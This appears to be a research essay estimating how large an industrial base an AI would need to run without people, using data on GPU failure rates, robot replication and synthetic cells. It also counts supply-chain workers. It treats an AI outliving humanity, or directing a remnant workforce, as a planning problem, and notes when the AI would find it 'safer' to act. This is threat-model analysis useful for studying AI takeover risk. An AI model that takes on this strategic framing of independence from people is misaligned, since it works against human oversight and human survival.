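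AI Impacts is much less optimistic about the inheritance. It argues that grids and chip plants depend on local knowledge that engineers gain through apprenticeship and experience, and that other organizations have found this expertise hard to copy. This is a serious problem for keeping a national grid or a chip plant running, but it matters less for a solar farm and a few hundred servers, where most repairs involve swapping parts. The inheritance could probably keep a small AI population going for some years, but the plants that make new chips are among the hardest parts of it to maintain.

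### How fast chips fail

The most useful public figures come from the training run for Meta's language model Llama 3.1, which used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs and had 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* converts this to one failure per 50,000 hours of GPU use, which gives a λ of about 0.175 a year. This is higher than the rate at which chips die, because it counts every interruption, including those from faulty network cables.

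Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs, equivalent to about 6% of the GPUs a year, and another 72 to faults in the GPUs' main memory, or about 3% a year. Some of the faulty GPUs probably worked again after a reset, so 6% may overstate the permanent losses from those faults. Only two of the servers' ordinary processors failed. If each server had two of them, their failure rate was about 0.3% a year. A simple digging robot could run on ordinary processors, so an AI might run out of GPUs to think with long before it lacked chips to control machines.

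Some operators have had more trouble. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2–5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, where many failures needed repair by the vendor. If nobody repaired these failures, λ would be between 0.24 and 0.62 a year. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) used two and a half years of error data from Delta, a large research system, to project that operators of larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures. An AI would likewise have to hold back part of its inherited stock as spares.

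The formula assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, and a 54-day run is too short to show whether that holds for ten years. If chips wear out at a certain age, the number of working chips would eventually fall much faster than the formula predicts. But an AI could run its chips cooler, or leave half of them switched off in dry storage. The servers in Microsoft's sealed undersea container failed at an eighth of the usual rate, which suggests that careful handling could help a lot.

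### How fast robots could multiply

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes how physical production might grow once AI can do people's mental work. At first, people would still do the physical labor, but AI would direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them work and advise each one in real time. Forethought estimates that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and better-run firms about three times as productive. The number of manual workers might also double as people left office jobs. The combined gain is about tenfold, and Forethought says in the note's summary that it expects this within a few years.

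Robots would then gradually take over the physical work, until a network of factories could make more robots and factories without human labor, though no single robot would copy itself. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human workers, and later ones to take more efficient shapes. It also describes a final stage of nanotechnology, which would need a different kind of machine.

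The period of AI-directed human labor could help an AI only if it came before the workers were gone. It would then leave the AI a larger stock of factories, robots and chips.

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought estimates in two ways that self-replicating robots could at first double about once a year using present physical technology. One method compares the output of factories with their cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both figures as billions), so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought thinks that better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and that its other corrections matter less. The calculation is crude, because much of that output is food, medicine and other goods that can't be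 turned into factories.

The other method starts with the same kind of payback calculation as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Forethought assumes that a $100,000 robot works three times as many hours as a US manual worker earning $40,000 a year and is twice as productive per hour, so it pays for itself in five months. But rapid growth would require new factories, and building a factory costs much more than renting space in one for a short time. Building one in weeks instead of a year or two would cost even more. These corrections raise the doubling time to one or two years, and savings on human mental labor lower it to about one year.

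Forethought's main text puts the doubling time on the order of a year, but its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The longer estimate is probably more accurate for an industry without people, since one of Forethought's reasons for optimism is that people would help make the early robots.

Unlike Turyshev's growth formula, neither method subtracts robots that wear out. If robots built enough new robots to double their number every year but lasted only three years on average, their number would instead double every 1.9 years. If they lasted less than about 17 months, their number would shrink.

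Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar doubling time from more detailed data. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. For an economy with a single industry that reinvested everything, the calculation would be

g = (1 − a − d) / b

where g is the yearly growth rate, a is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b is the equipment needed per unit of yearly output. Binder's model applies the same balance to all the industries at once and finds the mix that grows fastest. The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g.

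The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a growth rate of 0.85 a year if labor is free and factories run day and night, apart from normal downtime. The cost of robots and computing lowers it to 0.79, and higher mining and fuel costs lower it to 0.70. Waiting for new factories and equipment lowers it to 0.59, which is a doubling time of 1.2 years. With no downtime at all, the doubling time would be nine months. The paper's third part gives a doubling time of four to eight months if industry uses existing methods more cleverly, for example by building cheaper factories that don't last as long.

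This is good evidence that a fully automated economy could grow quickly, but the model assumes closure from the start. The modeled economy has no foreign trade and already contains every industry it needs. The model would not cover an AI that inherited many working factories but could not run a chip plant, however many robots it had.

Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for rapid growth. On the fastest growth path, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder therefore expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. An industry without people could stop producing for consumption, which now takes about four-fifths of output. But it would lack the human workers who Binder suggests might crowd into factories during the early boom. Even working around the clock, 10,000 robots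 would supply less than half as many hours as the 103,000 people Ford employed at the Rouge in 1929.

### Waiting for solar panels to repay their energy

Solar power also limits how fast an industry that runs on it can grow, because a panel provides no net energy for making more panels until it has produced as much as it took to make. If that takes P years, the growth rate can't exceed 1/P per year, even if nothing else uses energy.

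The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates P as 1.57 years for a US power supply based on today's large solar farms, counting all the equipment needed to build it. The growth rate therefore can't exceed 0.64 a year, so the industry needs at least 13 months to double. When Binder includes the other industries, the maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year and the minimum doubling time rises to 17 months. Forethought's estimate of one year therefore looks slightly too fast for an industry that relies on present solar technology, and four to eight months looks much too fast.

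The objection has less force at the beginning, because people have already used the energy needed to make the inherited panels. If 10,000 robots and their servers need 14 megawatts, 10 million need 14 gigawatts, a small fraction of the world's existing solar capacity. Furnaces and factories would need much more. Inherited coal and gas plants would also avoid the payback problem, since the current payback time for US power generation is only about a month. But robots would have to keep supplying them with fuel.

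Better panels could also raise the limit. Binder sketches a system in which every component lasts one year instead of 25. Its panels use layers of perovskite, a material that absorbs light well in very thin films, though nobody yet makes such panels on a large scale. The system, including storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, would take about 10 days to generate the energy used to make it. After allowing for the factories that make it and the time they take to build, Binder puts its shortest doubling time at 16 days. But even if energy were free, the economy's growth rate with current methods would be only about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would become the limit.

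Short-lived panels would suit an industry that was already growing fast but would be dangerous for one that might stall. A robot workforce that relied on them would have no power left if it had to stop building for two years while it solved another problem.

### Working through an example

Suppose an AI inherits 10,000 robots and needs 10 million before it can run every industry it depends on. The target is a guess, based on the millions of robots that Cotra thinks an AI civilization would need. K is then 1,000, which takes about ten doublings. The table gives the share of the inherited GPUs that would still work when the AI reaches the target. The last column gives the longest doubling time that would leave 10% of them working, which might be enough for the AI.

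| Basis for failure rate | λ per year | T = 4 months | T = 1 year | T = 2 years | Longest T that leaves 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, faulty GPUs only | 0.061 | 82% | 54% | 30% | 3.8 years |
| Meta, every interruption | 0.175 | 56% | 17% | 3% | 1.3 years |
| IBM, 2% a month | 0.24 | 45% | 9% | 0.8% | 11 months |
| IBM, 5% a month | 0.62 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.0005% | 4.5 months |

Combining the two formulas gives the share left as K^(−1.44 × λ × T). Since λ and T appear only as a product, halving the failure rate helps as much as halving the doubling time. The size of the task matters less than either. With a λ of 0.175 and a T of one year, needing 100 million robots instead of 10 million would cut the share left from 17% to 10%, while doubling λ or T would cut it to 3%.

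Within the ranges in the table, the failure rate matters most. Raising λ from its lowest value to its highest cuts the share left from 54% to 0.2% when T is one year, while lengthening T from its shortest value to its longest cuts it from 56% to 3% when λ is 0.175. Much of the difference between the failure rates probably comes from repair, since the higher rates assume no repairs. A robot workforce that could diagnose and fix servers would therefore gain more at first than one that was slightly better at building factories.

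But T is much less certain than λ. Engineers have measured failure rates on real chips, whereas no industry without workers has ever doubled. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double. At that rate, ten doublings would take 60 years, and even the lowest failure rate would leave less than 3% of the GPUs working.

The doubling time could also change as the industry grows. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, because robots get cheaper to make as production grows. If T started at one year and halved after every three doublings, the ten doublings would take 5.4 years instead of 10, and 39% of the GPUs would survive at a λ of 0.175. If the first doubling took four years and the second took two, as Binder expects for electricity, and each later one took a year, the ten doublings would take 14 years and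 9% of the GPUs would survive.

The calculation so far ignores the growing number of robots that the surviving chips have to run. On Binder's figures, one GPU can run about four robots, so a million inherited GPUs could run 4 million on the first day, but fewer each year. With the same λ and a T of one year, the number of robots would reach the number the surviving chips could run after about seven years, at 1.2 million. From then on, the AI would need new chips just to keep its existing robots running. With 10 million GPUs, this would happen after nine and a half years, at 7.5 million robots, so ten times as many chips would delay it by less than three years.

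A similar limit applies to anything the robots salvage but can't yet make. Freitas and Merkle point out that exponential growth requires abundant inputs, and that a population living on limited resources levels off in an S-shaped curve. Robots built from scrapped cars could multiply quickly while the cars lasted, but this would not show that they could multiply without the cars. Adding more robots of the same kind also doesn't close a gap in what they can make. If the first working chip plant took ten years to build, that time would hardly depend on T, and the inherited chips would have to last until the plant was working.

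### If a few people remained

A small human workforce could relax these limits. In the arrangement that Cotra and Lee discussed, unskilled people with cameras and earpieces would do the manual jobs that robots could not yet manage, using knowledge supplied by the AI.

Lee expects this to become theoretically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. He objects to Cotra's figure of a thousand people, arguing that an AI that needed so few bodies could use robots that broke down every week and constantly repair or replace them. He expects the work to take tens of millions of bodies, and at that scale it gets difficult to replace people with unreliable robots.

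Cotra answers that she is imagining millions of robots working alongside the people, as in today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down. This makes her figure of a thousand people less strange, but it still requires the robots to do almost all the work. A million robots working around the clock put in as many hours as 4.4 million people working 2,000 hours a year. Doing even 1% of that work would take about 44,000 people. For a thousand to be enough, the robots would have to do more than 99.97% of it.

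Lee's number implies a much larger industry. If 20 million people did 1% of the work, the other 99% would take about 450 million robots, which is within the range of 100 million to a billion that he mentions elsewhere in the conversation. So he and Cotra may disagree more about how much of the modern economy an AI would need than about what robots can do.

Binder makes a related calculation for an economy that still has all its people. If humans had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people whose other jobs had been automated could do the remaining tasks. He expects those tasks to be automated by then. A workforce of a thousand would have no displaced workers to draw on, so at the same ratio it could support an industry with the labor of only 20,000 people, about a fifth of the number at Ford's Rouge plant. The thousand would also need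 food, water and medicine, so the industry would have to keep some of the farms and factories that a purely robotic one could leave out.

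## The view that microscopic replicators would make the base tiny

The estimates so far, whether in tons, robots or people, assume conventional machinery with parts that factories cut, cast or print. Some writers think machines the size of bacteria would completely change the answer. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can copy itself from simple food. If engineers could build something similar that also made useful products, the seed of an industry might fit in a test tube.

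### Replication time and mass

Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial replicators, several of which existed only on paper. The masses span nearly 20 orders of magnitude, and the trendline is

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ × M^(1/4)

where t is in seconds and M is in kilograms. (A later passage in the book prints 10⁸, but its results fit 10⁷.) Because of the fourth root, a replicator 10,000 times lighter copies itself ten times faster. For a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, M^(1/4) is about 0.00018 and t is about 3,200 seconds, or 53 minutes. For a 100-ton factory, M^(1/4) is about 18 and t is ten years.

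| Replicator | Mass | Time from the formula | Time its designers assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 4.5 months |
| Lunar factory, 1980 | 100 tons | 10 years | 1 year |
| Interstellar probe, 1980 | 443 tons | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle write that all three designs lie close to the trendline. That is fair on a chart that covers ten orders of magnitude in time, but the lunar factory would still replicate ten times faster than the formula predicts. The probe's position depends on the source, since Freitas and Gilbreath gave its replication time as 500 years.

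The main physical reason for the trend is that smaller machines move their parts shorter distances. The tip of a robot arm can move at about the same speed whatever the arm's size, so an arm a thousandth as long finishes each movement in about a thousandth of the time. By this reasoning, replication time should be proportional to length, and so to the cube root of mass, which would give small machines an even larger advantage than scaling with the fourth root. Small organisms also produce a greater mass of offspring relative to their own mass.

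Freitas and Merkle turn this into an economic argument. They guess that a machine shop or industrial park could copy itself in months to a year. Growing a millionfold takes about 20 doublings, so it would take 2 to 20 years. Investors would have to pay skilled operators throughout, and the factory might be obsolete by the end. Replicators that copied themselves in 1,000 seconds could grow a millionfold in about five and a half hours. The book gives 2.5 days, which is about ten times too long. Freitas and Merkle conclude that commercial replicators make sense only at microscopic scale.

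An AI without people would have at least as much reason as investors do to want fast growth, because an industry that doubled ten times in a few hours instead of ten years would lose almost none of its inherited chips in that time.

### Other things that set the speed

The trend is a poor guide to how fast any particular machine could copy itself, because the data mix quantities that are not really comparable. Freitas and Merkle used the time to first flowering for trees, the time between divisions for bacteria and the length of pregnancy for mammals. A human therefore counts as replicating in nine months, although a newborn takes many years to become a working copy of its parents. The book also leaves open whether the scaling laws of living things apply to machines.

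Being small allows fast copying but doesn't guarantee it, because replication times also vary enormously at a single size. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) puts the fastest doubling time for a bacterium at about 500 seconds, and reports that bacteria in extreme environments can take almost eight orders of magnitude longer, or roughly a thousand years. The formula predicts a difference in replication time of only five orders of magnitude between a bacterium and a 100-ton factory.

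How a replicator organizes its work may matter more than its mass. Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, analyzes machines that would build things by putting atoms in place mechanically. The time such a machine needs to copy itself is

g = s / (n × a)

where s is the number of operations needed to build a copy, n is the number of units working and a is the number of operations each performs per second. Hall's simplest design is a single arm of about 10 million atoms that places 100 atoms a second, so it copies itself in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Adding a second identical arm would not help, because s would double along with n. The most complex design has about 100 specialized assembly lines. It contains 2 trillion atoms but places a million billion a second, so it copies itself in 2 milliseconds. It is 200,000 times heavier than the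 simple arm and 50 million times faster, the opposite of what the trendline would suggest.

Hall proposes using simple machines to build better ones. One simple arm working alone would need more than 600 years to build the complex system. If it first copied itself for 17 generations and all the copies then worked together, the job would take three weeks. The limit would then be how quickly someone could design the next machine, which might suit an AI well. But Hall chose these figures to mark the extremes of what might be possible, and nobody has built either machine. The simple arm would also receive its instructions by broadcast, so it would lack information closure.

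Crowding would slow down even a very good microscopic replicator. A single cell in a pond has food all around it and sheds heat easily, but the growth of a ton of cells in a tank depends on how well pumps bring in food and cooling carries away heat. A self-sufficient industry would have to make the tanks and pumps too.

### What living cells prove

Living cells show that a complete self-replicating system can be microscopic. Cyanobacteria, for example, build themselves from light, air, water and a few minerals, which is close to full closure in matter, energy and information. No design for a lunar factory is supported by evidence this strong.

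Cells are much weaker evidence that engineers could build microscopic factories to make whatever they wanted. Hall calls cells an apparent existence proof for self-replication, but notes that they can use only certain kinds of reaction, which limits their speed, their power and the materials they can make. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder doubts that anything like algae could power an economy. He notes that the fastest cyanobacteria and microalgae double every couple of hours, but can't generate electricity for a grid, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances.

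A reader who commented on Forethought's note was more optimistic. Fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and insects rebuild their bodies during metamorphosis. The reader suggested that engineers might quickly grow a large mass of small creatures, then merge and transform it into "biorobots" that could build factories and would not need a worldwide supply chain. But fruit flies grow fast partly because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine used ready-made parts from its surroundings. An industry of biorobots would also have to include their food and the land or tanks to grow it in.

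The smallest possible cell is far too small to be a practical limit on the base. Freitas and Merkle describe a 1999 study for the US National Academy of Sciences that concluded a free-living cell with modern biochemistry needs at least 250 to 450 kinds of protein and a diameter of 200 to 300 nanometers. Such a cell would weigh around 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. One participant calculated a minimum of 172 nanometers, but that cell would have to get all its amino acids, fatty acids and other building blocks ready-made. Cells of 50 nanometers might be possible if a single kind of molecule could perform the functions of both DNA and protein, but nobody has found one.

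Freitas and Merkle guess that a fully autonomous replicating machine could not be much smaller than 100 nanometers, though they say nobody had studied the question seriously. A manipulator might be only 10 to 20 nanometers across if people powered and steered it from outside and supplied it with finished parts.

### The laboratory route

In her conversation with Lee, which was mostly about humanoid robots, Cotra describes a second way for AI to become self-sufficient, which might come before there are enough capable robots. She can imagine superintelligent systems in a data center directing people and robots in biology laboratories, which might produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She does not give a probability for this, but finds it hard to argue that it is very low.

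Lee does not rule this out, and thinks a smart enough AI would probably find something that worked. But he thinks this could plausibly require a different kind of technology and decades of development. He points out that airplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody is close to building a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. The two disagree mainly about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any human could invent radically new technology.

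On Cotra's route, the base becomes small only after the research succeeds. Until then the AI needs laboratories, reagents, instruments and manual labor, so it would be safer for it to finish the research while people still supply them.

Research on synthetic cells suggests that microscopic replicators are still far off. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) described a chemical system that could replicate and evolve, fed only on small molecules, as "now conceivable." Lecommandoux and Kellay (2026), in *Accounts on Synthetic Cells*, still call building a synthetic cell a long-term target.

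The biggest recent advance is SpudCell, which Kate Adamala's group at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026), it is the first cell assembled from nonliving components that grows, copies its DNA and divides. Adamala compares it to the Wright brothers' first airplane and a modern cell to a Boeing 787. SpudCell has no genes for processing food or making ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, so the researchers deliver food and ribosomes in tiny bubbles that merge with the cell.

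The ribosomes come from the bacterium *E. coli*. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* reports that the cells falter after about five generations. One possible reason is that the genome is split into separate pieces of DNA, and by then only about 30% of the cells have the full set. Michael Jewett, a bioengineer at Stanford who was not involved, says the field is "pretty far away from something that's fully self-replicating."

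Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026), in *PURE makes PURE*, tested one part of closure directly. PURE is a mixture that makes proteins outside any cell, and it contains purified ribosomes, 36 other proteins and smaller ingredients. Mottaghi and Maerkl had one batch make all 36 proteins, purified them, and used them to run a second batch, which worked. So PURE has qualitative closure for these proteins, or close to it, since traces of some of them may have come in with the ribosomes.

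The mixture is far from quantitative closure. The first batch contained 350 micrograms of the 36 proteins and produced 28 micrograms of new ones, or 8% as much. If every batch produced 8% of the protein it started with, the third generation of copies would contain 0.05% of the original amount. Mottaghi and Maerkl estimate that the mixture would have to make about ten times as much protein to sustain itself, and they would still have to supply the ribosomes and purify the proteins.

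These results are less discouraging than they look, because an AI could modify living cells, which already copy themselves, instead of building one from nothing. *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes* reports that researchers revived dead bacteria by giving them a synthetic genome, although the method relied on the dead cells' own machinery for making proteins. But biologists do not fully understand even very simple cells. *Challenges in observing transcription–translation for bottom-up synthetic biology* notes that one minimal bacterium has 473 genes, of which 79 have no known function. Making cells produce things no cell has ever made would probably be harder than keeping them alive.

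AI can already help with some of the laboratory work. NTI's *AIxBio horizon scan winter 2025 2026*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found that language models could write code for robots that handle liquids. It also found that these robots were not widespread and that AI-designed enzymes were often less efficient than natural ones.

The slow progress since 2006 supports Lee's guess of decades, if research continues at the pace of human scientists. It is much weaker evidence of how long a far more capable AI would take, which is the case Cotra has in mind. Such an AI could think of experiments faster, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and tests to finish.

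### Materials without computers

An AI with replicators that make materials would still need a way to make the computers it runs on. Suppose a microbe turned air, water and sunlight into plastics and fuel. It could replace some wells, refineries and chemical plants, and it might feed any people who remained. Even if it could also purify silicon, the AI would still need a plant to turn the silicon into chips and replace failed GPUs, as well as equipment to power and cool the chips.

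Hall's machines might be different, because a device that could place atoms anywhere would not be limited to the chemistry of life. Hall expects that such machines could build wires and switches into their own parts, given progress in molecular electronics. If they could also build a power supply and processors good enough to run an AI, the minimum base might be tiny. But the circuits in Hall's design only pass instructions to a robot's motors, which is far simpler than running an AI.

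## How much of today's economy an AI's supply chain needs

Most jobs in a rich country exist to serve people directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 170 million jobs in the United States in 2025. About 72 million were in health care, education, retail, hotels, restaurants and entertainment, which would have no customers if everyone died. Mining, utilities, construction, manufacturing, transport and warehousing together had 29 million jobs, and many of those workers made food, homes or cars for people.

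The industry that serves AI must therefore be smaller than the whole economy. Estimating how much smaller is harder, because the same steel mill may supply both a chip plant and a refrigerator maker. People who expect the minimum industrial base to be small assume that a designer could separate these uses, while those who expect it to be huge doubt this.

### Adding up indirect needs

Economists study such connections with input-output analysis, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Binder used it to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. It starts with a table, A, of what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output. Here is an invented example with three industries:

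| Purchases per dollar of output | Electricity industry | Machinery industry | Chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Machinery | $0.20 | $0 | $0.20 |
| Chips | $0 | $0.10 | $0 |

Suppose a customer orders $100 of chips. This order is the final demand, d. To fill it, the chip industry buys $10 of electricity and $20 of machinery. Those suppliers then need $2 of electricity, $2 of machinery and $2 of chips, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Adding up all the rounds gives the total output of each industry, x:

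x = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + … = (I − A)⁻¹ d

I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. With a single industry, the formula would reduce to d / (1 − a), the sum of the same kind of series as the one for a factory's parts list.

Suppose the workers who make all this spend 30 cents of every dollar of output on consumer goods, and each dollar of consumer goods takes 10 cents of electricity and 10 cents of machinery to make.

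| Industry | Final demand | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds | All rounds, with workers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0 | $10 | $2 | $0.40 | $12.50 | $20.10 |
| Machinery | $0 | $20 | $2 | $0.80 | $23.00 | $31.30 |
| Chips | $100 | $0 | $2 | $0.20 | $102.30 | $103.10 |
| Consumer goods | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $66.20 |

If robots replaced the workers, the consumer goods industry would disappear. Electricity output would fall by 38% and machinery output by 27%, but chip output would hardly change. In this example, the industry that serves the chip buyer is easy to separate in theory. It needs less from each basic industry, but it still needs all of them.

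Some connections between industries are less obvious. In *Table 4.—Commodity-by-Commodity*, an older table for the United States, delivering $1,000 of metal ore requires 77 cents' worth of livestock, even though such tables normally leave out the food that miners buy with their wages. A robotic mine could probably do without the livestock, but the table can't show this because it records only what industries buy, not what they need.

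Input-output tables have the same weakness as measuring closure by mass. They count a dollar of cement the same as a dollar of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print chips. The method can therefore estimate how much work an AI's supply chain takes, but not how many different processes it includes.

### From dollars to workers

Multiplying each industry's output in x by the number of workers it employs per dollar of output gives a headcount. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix* does this for the United States. Each column gives the jobs in every industry that $1 million of one industry's product generates. The bureau took these tables offline in February 2026 because some of the underlying data were wrong, and said it would publish updated ones with its next projections.

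*Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, uses an earlier edition and divides the jobs into three groups. Direct jobs are in the industry that makes the product. Supplier jobs provide its materials and replace its worn-out buildings and equipment. Induced jobs, such as those in shops, doctors' offices and schools, depend on the other workers' spending and taxes. An industry without people would still need the work in the first two groups but little in the third.

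The Economic Policy Institute's *Employment multipliers per $1 million in final demand, all private-sector industries* gives these figures for the industries that matter most to AI:

| Industry | Direct jobs per $1 million | Supplier jobs | Induced jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 2.96 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
| Industrial machinery, including chip-making equipment | 2.83 | 4.38 | 4.22 |
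| Electrical equipment | 3.35 | 3.94 | 3.51 |
| Construction | 5.45 | 4.80 | 4.88 |
| Electric power | 1.06 | 4.23 | 1.75 |
| Iron and steel mills | 0.81 | 5.01 | 2.47 |
| Basic chemicals | 0.69 | 5.63 | 2.25 |
| Metal ore mining | 1.17 | 3.73 | 1.81 |
| Trucking | 5.01 | 5.42 | 4.16 |

Heavy industry employs few people on site. A million dollars of steel takes less than one worker at the mill and about five at its suppliers. Automating the mill would therefore remove only a small part of the labor needed to make the steel.

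### The workers behind 30 gigawatts of AI

A useful starting point is all the computing that AI ran on at about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI computing, including cooling, networking and other equipment as well as the chips, has a power demand in the tens of gigawatts. That is comparable to New York State, whose demand peaks at about 31 gigawatts. The market research firm IDC estimates that the world invested $318 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

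Suppose that $220 billion of this went to chips and servers, $49 billion to electrical and cooling equipment, and $49 billion to construction. Suppose also that the data centers drew 30 gigawatts all year at $80 per megawatt-hour, which cost $21 billion. If we treat all the computing hardware as semiconductors, the institute's figures give the following count.

| Purchase | Spending | Direct jobs | Supplier jobs | Induced jobs |
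|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $220 billion | 651,000 | 605,000 | 645,000 |
| Electrical and cooling equipment | $49 billion | 164,000 | 193,000 | 172,000 |
| Construction | $49 billion | 267,000 | 235,000 | 239,000 |
| Electricity | $21 billion | 22,000 | 89,000 | 37,000 |
| Total | $339 billion | 1.10 million | 1.12 million | 1.09 million |

The table has no separate rows for metals, chemicals, mining, machinery and freight because the supplier jobs already include their workers. The count excludes the people who run the data centers. The US industry that includes them had 480,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but many of those jobs involve other work, such as web hosting. Adding all 480,000 would raise the total of direct and supplier jobs by about a fifth.

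The three groups total 3.3 million workers. Without people to feed, house, treat and teach, most of the induced jobs would disappear, leaving 2.2 million. But a robotic industry would still need some of the induced government work, such as repairing the roads its trucks use, and it might not need some supplier jobs, such as those of accountants.

The saving of one-third also depends on which of the institute's tables one uses. The summary table gives 11.6 induced jobs per $1 million for durable manufacturing, but every durable-goods industry in the detailed table has fewer than five. The summary figure therefore can't be an average of the detailed ones, so the count above uses the detailed table.

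### What moves the estimate most

The figure of 2.2 million looks more precise than it is. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Workers, without induced jobs |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 2.2 million |
| Prices have risen, so each dollar pays for a fifth fewer workers | 1.8 million |
| Half of the spending on chips and servers is profit that pays for no work | 1.6 million |
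| The industry only replaces a sixth of its equipment each year | 0.6 million |
| The real supply chain uses five times as many workers per dollar | 11 million |

The first three changes together reduce the count to about 400,000 workers. A reasonable range is therefore 400,000 to 11 million, and the true figure for the industry as it was in 2025 is probably above 2.2 million.

The main reason is that most of the work happens outside the United States. The count includes 651,000 direct jobs in chips and servers, but the whole US semiconductor and electronic component industry had only 379,000 jobs in 2025. The count applies American productivity to factories in Taiwan and South Korea and to mines in much poorer countries, where the same work often takes more people. The bureau's tables also cover only domestic jobs, so they leave out the foreign workers who make imported parts and materials.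 A factor of five is probably too high for the chain as a whole, since much of the money goes to rich countries.

Growth is the next largest factor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of the year was new. At that year's prices, the whole stock would have cost about $480 billion. If equipment lasts six years, the middle of AI Impacts' range for GPUs, replacing it costs $80 billion a year, a quarter of what the world spent in 2025. Buildings last longer than GPUs, so this estimate is somewhat high.

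How profit is treated matters because AI chips sell for far more than they cost to make. The institute assumes that income going to the owners of capital pays for replacing buildings and equipment. This may be roughly right for a steel mill, but it would count much of a chip designer's profit as work for builders and machine makers.

How the spending is divided among chips, equipment and construction makes little difference to the number of jobs. Chips have the fewest direct and supplier jobs per $1 million, 5.7, and construction has the most, 10.3. Even moving all the money from chips to construction would less than double the number of jobs.

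Definitions can have a larger effect. FRED's *Employment for Manufacturing*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series, gives 194,200 jobs in semiconductor manufacturing in 2025, about half the figure that includes other electronic components. For power generation, Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Quietly Rolls Out Latest Yearly Energy Jobs Report* cites a government count of 933,800 workers in 2024, almost six times the 158,900 the bureau gives for 2025. The larger count probably includes people who build and supply power plants, while the smaller one covers only the companies that run them.

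### How many robots would do the same work

The number of robots that could replace W workers is

R = W × p × 2,000 / (h × s)

where p is the share of the work that needs a body, 2,000 is the hours a person works in a year, h is the hours a robot works in a year, and s is the robot's speed relative to a person. AI software would do the rest of the work, such as design and scheduling.

Suppose that 60% of the work needs a body, and that robots work 80% of the time, or about 7,000 hours a year.

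| Workers | Robots at human speed | At half speed | At quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 | 270,000 |
| 2.2 million | 380,000 | 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| 11 million | 1.9 million | 3.8 million | 7.5 million |

These robots would also wear out, and building replacements would take more labor. In input-output terms, robots take the place of households as an extra industry that supplies labor and uses goods. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and lasts five years. At the institute's rate for industrial machinery, replacing it takes 0.14 of a worker's time each year. At half speed, every 100 robots need another five to maintain the workforce, which raises the total from 750,000 to about 790,000.

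In the worst case in the table, the supply chain needs five times as much labor per dollar and the robots work at a quarter of human speed. Every 100 robots then need 49 more to produce their replacements. Those 49 need 24 more, and so on, so upkeep doubles the total to about 15 million. At one-eighth of human speed, nearly all the robots' work would go into replacing themselves, so halving their speed would far more than double the number needed.

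The range includes the millions of robots that Cotra thinks an AI civilization would need. A complete industry might need many more robots than the range covers, because the calculation assumes that robots could take over a small share of the work in each industry.

### A share of a mill or the whole mill

In her conversation with Lee, Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, several times the 3.3 million in the full count. Her guess is close to the high estimate, which assumes five times the labor per dollar, only if that estimate includes induced jobs, meaning the people who serve the workers. The direct, supplier and induced jobs then total almost 17 million. But sustaining an AI population does not require tripling its computing in a year. If the industry only replaced what wore out, the high estimate without induced jobs would fall from 11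 million to about 3 million.

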